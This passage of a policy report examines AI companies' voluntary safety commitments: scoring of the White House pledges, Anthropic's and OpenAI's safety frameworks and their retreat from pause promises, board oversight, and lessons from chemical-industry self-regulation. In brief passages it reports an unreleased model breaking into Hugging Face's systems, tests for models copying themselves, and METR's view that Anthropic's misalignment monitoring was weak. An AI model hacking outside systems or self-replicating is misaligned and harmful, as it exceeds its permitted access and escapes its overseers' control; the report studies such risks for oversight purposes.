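Only the same two companies had evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list. Several others ran red-teaming exercises but did not describe them well enough. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises but received no points for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

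Half the companies scored zero on bounties. This is odd, because a company has to advertise a bounty programme for it to work. Wang and colleagues linked the result to an argument in earlier research that company policies discourage outside testing, because researchers who probe a model without explicit legal protection may fear being sued.

Model weight security had the lowest average score, but the published paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The figures differ because the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default, since, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three included, and 8 of 48 (17%) without them. The lower figure is better because Palantir's points reflect no evidence of any security practice. It also fits the paper's statement that eleven companies,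 including Palantir, scored zero on this commitment.

No company showed evidence for all three weight security indicators. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two points, and Amazon and Google earned one each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for insider risk.

### Two adjustments to the study's figures

Without the watermarking indicators, the companies' mean score falls from 53.3% to about 47%. They earned 59 of the 64 points available for watermarking and 197 of the other 416. Wang and colleagues did not calculate the lower average, but it follows from their scores.

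That adjustment is a bit harsh, since it also removes points that companies like Google and Adobe earned for real work. Removing only the automatic points of the eight companies with no audio or image models leaves 224 of 448, or 50%. Either way, the researchers found adequate evidence for about half of what they looked for, but scores varied widely. With watermarking excluded, Forum members averaged about 71% and the other ten companies about 33%.

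The 75.6% agreement rate also makes the scoring look more reliable than it was, because two people who scored at random would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two scorers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree on everything.

Calculating kappa exactly requires each scorer's own rate of awarding points. Assume that both awarded them at the average rate of the final scores, 53.3%. By chance, both would then award a point in 0.533 × 0.533, or 28.4%, of cases, and both would withhold it in 0.467 × 0.467, or 21.8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 50.2%, and

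kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The two scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This result depends little on the assumed rates, since kappa would be 0.49 if both had awarded points 60% of the time. The researchers called the scorers' agreement "substantial", but a common convention classes a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate.

The kappa describes the first round, before four people discussed every disagreement, so the final scores are probably better. But the researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments, and discussion can settle on one reading of that wording without making it any less ambiguous.

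Some of the final scores look inconsistent. Amazon got no credit for helping businesses use AI in drug development and energy, because these were commercial services, but Palantir got the equivalent point for a partnership in which an energy company used its software. Palantir was also marked as passing on model weight security because it isn't a frontier developer, whereas Scale AI, whose main business is labelling data, got three zeros.

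Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from a single judgement and means very little. The gap between Microsoft and Nvidia, at more than 20 percentage points, is too large to be explained by a few debatable scores.

### How to read a zero

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence from the company that met their criterion, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence of it.

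This matters most for model weights. Some secrecy is sensible, because a company that described exactly how it guards its weights would help anyone trying to steal them. Anthropic scored zero because its safety framework described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. The company probably doesn't let every employee copy its most valuable asset, so the zero is weak evidence about its actual security.

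A zero has yet another meaning for Meta. The company published the weights of its Llama models, so the promise mattered only before each release.

Secrecy only partly excuses the low scores on security, though. Each of the three security points went to at least one company, and none had to publish detailed security plans to earn it. OpenAI, for example, named an internal system that controls access to its weights, which informs the public but would hardly help a thief. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the other low scores, because attackers would gain nothing from learning that a company pays for bug reports or funds courses for workers.

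The researchers gave a company a point for a helpful step even when it did something else that undermined that step. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this minimum standard because the White House had not set one, and they wondered whether promises this vague meant anything.

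The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what the sixteen companies did, because the researchers did not score them as they were before July 2023 or score any companies that never signed. Salesforce, for example, earned its child protection point for its role in a task force, and the study's source for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

### The checks after one year

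Two publications had checked on the companies in July 2024, a year after the commitments. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each promise, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, bounties and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, described the progress as welcome but with "big caveats", and it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

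Merve Hickok, a lecturer in AI policy, saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products, but thought they were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights at large. She called for regulation. The University of Michigan School of Information published her comments from the same article.

Wang and colleagues considered their results largely consistent with Heikkilä's, but the two agree only loosely. For the seven companies Heikkilä contacted, Wang and colleagues' scores average 57% on red-teaming and between 71% and 76% on bounties, information sharing and public reports, which reverses her order. The choice of indicators explains part of the difference. One of the three red-teaming points required tests for every listed danger, which few companies could show, while every company got an information-sharing point for joining the consortium.

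The second check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, described adherence as "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, which arguably still complied because the commitment was so loosely worded.

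Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it assessed its models for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor to self-copying. In the later study, neither company earned the point for covering all the listed dangers, which is consistent with Transformer's finding.

The two disagree about whether OpenAI's bounty programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for expanding the programme to include them, but they cited a document from 2023, a year before the complaint. OpenAI may have changed its rules more than once, but more likely one of the two misread them.

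Transformer could also use evidence that the study excluded. It repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI still got full marks for red-teaming in the study. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because the researchers scored a later flagship, o1, and their indicators covered whether tests took place and what they covered, not whether the testers had enough time. A company can therefore meet every indicator with hurried work.

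Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer that the companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He added that outsiders did not know the results of the red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for. Several people Transformer interviewed still considered the commitments a good first step, because they took little time to agree and let policymakers try out ideas before legislating. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

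### Three recommendations, applied to the 2026 accord

Wang and colleagues concluded with three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- They should be targeted at particular companies, or at a particular role such as developing models or running a platform.
- They should allow public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing in which each company explains what it did about each promise and whether it would have done so anyway.

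The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done on each. The page is Anthropic's own account, but critics can dispute its specific claims. Companies can be generous when they describe their own records. Meta claimed to have met its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers rejected this because the material was already public.

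The September 2026 accord is moderately precise. Whether a company has hired an outside auditor by 31 December would make a good indicator because the answer is yes or no, but whether its controls work as the company itself intends would not.

Mascellino reports that the accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, which makes it better targeted than the 2023 text. But it still gives Nvidia, mainly a chip designer, the same duties as OpenAI.

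The accord is weakest on public verification because nobody has to publish the auditors' findings. According to Duball, the New York Times reported from internal emails on the day the companies signed that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster model testing, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. As with GPT-4o two years earlier, the public learned about it from a leak. The researchers proposed a report after six months, which would be due at the end of March 2027, but the accord doesn't require one.

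## Companies' own safety policies and promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its decisions to release models to their test results, and OpenAI followed in December. None of the White House commitments, which Anthropic had signed in July, did this. The two policies were the first safety frameworks from major developers, and both included conditions under which the company would stop.

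### How a safety framework works

A framework has five steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, the level at which that capability becomes too dangerous for its current safeguards.
3. It tests its models, during training as well as before release.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against theft of the weights and against misuse by customers.
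5. If those safeguards fall short, the company holds back, either by delaying the release or by stopping training.

Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also need them if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

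Anthropic promised to test for these capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again by 39.6 units. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of 1.5 during testing before reaching 60.

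If a model triggered a test and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

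An ASL-3 model could be released only if world-class experts also spent many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from it, with its safeguards switched on, and failed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It graded each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

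A model scored high for weapons if it gave meaningful help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as someone who had taken an introductory biology course. OpenAI could still release such a model if refusals, monitoring or restrictions on who could use it lowered the grade to medium. A model that let anyone at all make a known weapon scored critical, and OpenAI would have to lower the grade to high before training it further.

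### Anthropic's biological weapons threshold in practice

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is the best documented example of a framework in use. In May 2025, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In a post explaining a later revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to build them.

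Anthropic never established that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity" and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

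This is decent evidence that a framework can get a company to act, though it comes from the company itself. It isn't evidence about whether a company would pause, because Anthropic had its safeguards ready and considered the cost of running them reasonable, so it didn't have to choose between following its policy and releasing its product.

Anthropic also loosened two related rules shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise to define tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, because it thought misuse through a jailbreak was more likely than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether the company was correcting a bad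 rule or avoiding one it was about to break.

Anthropic's revised policy also replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further training would affect the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that the science of testing could not yet support so precise a figure.

### The British request and the Seoul commitments

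Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in late October. The government published its own guidance alongside their replies. It covered nine areas of good practice, including "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for safety frameworks.

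Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and colleagues scored the replies against the guidance within days and found that no company met all of it. Like the later scoring of the White House commitments, this assessed only what companies had put in writing, but it held them all to the same standard, which none of them had written.

The early frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the US research institute IAPS comparing Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, tentatively suggested that a company could set its ASL-4 threshold at an annual risk of 0.01% or lower, measured before safeguards, and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. A figure like that would let outsiders argue about whether a model exceeded it. But estimating such a small risk for an event that has never happened would be very hard, and two honest analysts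 could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Pausing had been the policy of a couple of American companies, and now firms from several continents had promised it, including Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in China. Four more companies signed later.

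By the end of 2025, the evaluation non-profit METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked nine leading developers in June 2026 and found frameworks at five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the commitments in Seoul but still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline. The commitments set no penalty for this, and neither company appears to have faced any.

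A company that published its policy on time could still change it later. In an account of its commitments submitted just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule that only models scoring medium or below could be deployed. It replaced its framework two months later.

### What happened to the promises to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic reworded the promise over the next two years but kept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

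That promise ended on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A conditional promise to delay remains, in an appendix about competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary in two situations:

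- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then hold back until its own are at least as good.

Neither condition covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Keeping a promise to stop would hurt a company most in that situation, which is arguably the one that worried people in the first place. Anthropic would also need clear or strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models before either condition applied, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell.

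After readers complained that parts of the text were unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). This is true but adds little, because any company may stop training its own models.

OpenAI had changed its terms earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high or critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions constrain OpenAI more than anything in Anthropic's appendix about moving ahead in a close race, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

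The 2025 text is in one way more explicit about stopping than the 2023 original. If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2023 it promised only to reduce the risk before continuing development. But OpenAI writes the new safeguards standard, so it also controls how long the halt lasts.

The 2025 revision also weakened outside checking. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. Under the new version, it brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and they are available. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks and now handles it through other policies.

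The first serious test of these promises came in August 2026. OpenAI had determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

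This is the closest any of these companies has come to publicly doing what it promised in its framework. It is hard to know how much the framework influenced the decision, because a model that breaks into another company's computers would give any management a reason to stop. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. AFP reported in October that members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra, so any hold on that system was brief.

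The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI confirm this for those two companies, although OpenAI's change mainly concerns how strict its safeguards must be. The evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from the institute's index, in which one reviewer judged that DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid.

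### The argument about stopping alone

Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic argues that a pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

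Another reason was that Anthropic thought one firm might be unable to build some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the world's best-equipped hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as capabilities grew, but in the US they had mostly turned towards competitiveness. It could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

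That last consideration is to its credit, because a quiet weakening would have been much harder to spot. The argument about rivals is also reasonable in principle, because nobody is safer if one company's pause only sends its customers to a worse one.

Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the promise. The 2023 policy included an exception for it, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. In 2026 it extended the exception to ordinary commercial rivals, while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

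The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" One of the index's reviewers likewise thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

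Critics argue that a promise to stop affects rivals as well as the company making it. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If strict policies can spread this way, loose ones can too. If every company relaxes its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

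Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what one thinks it promised. The 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it, with board approval and public notice, and the company said the policy would evolve. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the original as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, and few people would rely much on a promise to pause that the company can withdraw before it has to pause. The amendment followed the rules, but it removed most of what made the policy worth announcing.

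In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is stronger than anything the companies have written, but it has some basis in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The policy sets out what the company must publish if it judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high and goes ahead anyway, partly because rivals' systems pose the same risk. Anthropic's board and trustees would have to approve such a decision.

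By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for an option to slow or pause development together. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the proposals depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping simultaneously on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and nobody had defined what would trigger or end a pause. OpenAI then paused its frontier training in August without any such agreement, which suggests that a company can stop alone for a while if it is worried enough.

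### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Summer 2026 index, seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. On the institute's scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
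| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute gave OpenAI a C+ overall in its text but a C in its table, which fits the scale better. Anthropic ranked first on safety frameworks even though the reviewers criticised its retreat, because its policy was still the most detailed and provided more outside review. The reviewers complained that thresholds in all the frameworks were rarely numerical, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that no published framework gave anyone much independent authority to stop a release.

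Besides grading companies, the institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the later call to ban the development of superintelligence. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed the call for a ban, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both are among the ten indicators in one of the six areas, so they can't have changed the overall scores much, but a company that disagrees with the institute about superintelligence is at a slight disadvantage.

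The reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators in each area, and not every reviewer grades every area. The institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the reviewers agreed, although they can for the scoring of the White House commitments. Almost any choice of weights would leave a gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind might disappear under some choices.

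### Who can enforce a company's policy on itself

A company's directors are the obvious people to enforce its safety policy. OpenAI's directors had unusual power, because a non-profit board controlled the business and owed its main duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

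The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is the clearest case of a board using its strongest power over an AI company's leader, and it was reversed within a week after staff and an investor opposed it. It did not test a safety framework, since OpenAI had not yet published one, and a law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. But directors who wanted to stop a valuable model would probably face the same opposition, because investors and employees with shares would lose money.

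OpenAI published its framework less than a month later. It makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, the default decision-maker. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse decisions, which is a strong check in principle, but the events of November 2023 give reason to doubt how readily a board would use it.

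The framework also relies on a specialist team to run the tests and warn of new dangers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the company can reorganise the team whenever it likes.

Anthropic gives its leaders and board similar roles. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk assessments and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

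Self-policing has caught some violations. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The disclosure was candid, but Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and relaxed the rule by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

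Version 3.0 improves on this. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an outside organisation must review it in some circumstances. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish criticism. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request a review and approve the reviewer. The company has accepted closer examination, but against a looser standard than the one it gave up in February.

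METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on the 2023 version of its safety policy. On 20 October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

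Readers could not have learned this from the public report. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up, so the public can't check much of METR's analysis.

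METR published that estimate on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The review may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic did not give it as a reason. Under the policy as rewritten in February, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to keep detailed logs of its AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. The company has to stop training only if one of the two conditions about its competitors applies, and it decides whether one does.

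## Whether a promise changes what a company does

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it had already planned to do. To find out whether the promise made a difference, one has to answer three questions:

- Did the company do what it promised?
- Would it have done so anyway?
- Did the action reduce harm?

The 53% average for the White House commitments measures only whether companies did what they promised, not whether they would have done it anyway. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a promise, so researchers estimate it from other companies or earlier years. Harm has to be measured separately, because a company can keep its promises and still release a dangerous model.

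### Selection and a worked example

Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't is a misleading test of whether a promise changes behavior, because companies choose whether to sign. A company that already red-teams its models and publishes reports has to change little to sign, so careful companies tend to sign first, and they would have scored better even without a promise. Researchers call this selection, and it may explain much of the gap between the July and September signatories of the White House commitments. Selection can also have the opposite effect, when a company with a poor record signs for the good publicity.

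A method called difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose a researcher scores two groups of companies on their safety practices, before and after one group signs a set of commitments. These scores are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Other companies | 35 | 50 | +15 |

Someone who looked only at the signatories would credit the promise with 20 points, and someone who compared the two groups at the end would credit it with 10. But the signatories started 5 points ahead, and the other companies gained 15 points without signing anything. The estimated effect is therefore

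(60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 points

This estimate assumes that, without the promise, the signatories would have gained the same 15 points as everyone else. If they were already hiring more safety staff and would have gained 20 points anyway, the promise had no effect. The estimate can also be too low. If the other companies gained 5 of their 15 points by copying the signatories, the signatories would have gained only 10 without the promise, and its real effect on them was 10. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but that does not prove they would have continued to.

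No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI companies. The scores from Wang and colleagues fill only one of the four cells in a table like this. A researcher could perhaps use archived documents to score the signatories as they were in early 2023. Finding a comparison group would be harder, because xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, three of the best-known developers that did not sign, were all founded in 2023 and have almost no earlier record to score.

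### The chemical industry's experience

Older industries provide better evidence, above all the American chemical industry. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each firm decided by how much. Firms assessed their own progress every year, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

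King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), had emissions figures from before the programme and for firms that never joined, because US plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. AI researchers have no comparable data. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

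The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, so the safer conclusion is only that members did no better than non-members.

One of King and Lenox's models works much like the invented example. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2, so the estimated effect of membership was roughly minus 9 points a year. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped by drawing outside attention to firms that had not joined. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what members would have done without the programme.

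The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a report on members alone would probably have looked impressive. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes such figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, based on members' data. The cut may be a real achievement, but the figure doesn't show whether the programme caused it.

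Responsible Care looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because firms chose whether to join, the researchers used regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year.

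Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, because a change of method cuts it by more than three-quarters. The larger estimate would also be wrong if firms under pressure over pollution modernised their plants in ways that happened to prevent accidents. Still, it makes sense that firms would take the safety codes more seriously than the pollution codes, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on neighbours.

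From 2005 the programme required members to get certified by an outside body. Critics of the White House commitments would most like to see this change in AI, but two studies found no clear benefit from it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

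Certification may have had a modest effect that these studies could not detect, particularly on accidents, which are rare. But a certifier can confirm that a firm follows a management code without learning whether the firm pollutes any less. The auditors that AI companies hire under the 2026 accord could have the same problem.

The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. To be certified, firms need an outside body to verify their systems. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which used data on thousands of US factories, found that cleaner companies were more likely to adopt the standard and that they improved further afterwards. Verification may matter most when a firm is deciding whether to join, because firms with problems that an audit would reveal have less reason to apply. Responsible Care added certification after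 its members had joined, so certification could not screen them in the same way.

### Voluntary environmental programmes in general

*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed the research on voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that they can be at best a modest supplement to regulation. The best-studied example is 33/50, a US programme that gave companies public recognition for reducing their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to cut these releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

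Releases fell by more than that, and one early study estimated that the programme had reduced them by about 28% in its first three years. Later researchers doubted that the programme had caused much of the decline. One study found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme started. Another found no benefit in the chemical industry once it excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals, which firms had to phase out anyway under rules implementing an international treaty.

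German cement makers met their promise without changing much. In 1995 German industry promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 it had fulfilled most of its commitments. But the cement industry's fuel efficiency had improved at about the same rate over the previous two decades, according to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, an article in *Resources*. The article summarises case studies of seven programmes in the US, Europe and Japan, with estimated effects ranging from zero to 28%. The highest estimate was for the 33/50 programme, while the effects of energy and climate programmes were always below 10% and typically nearer 5%.

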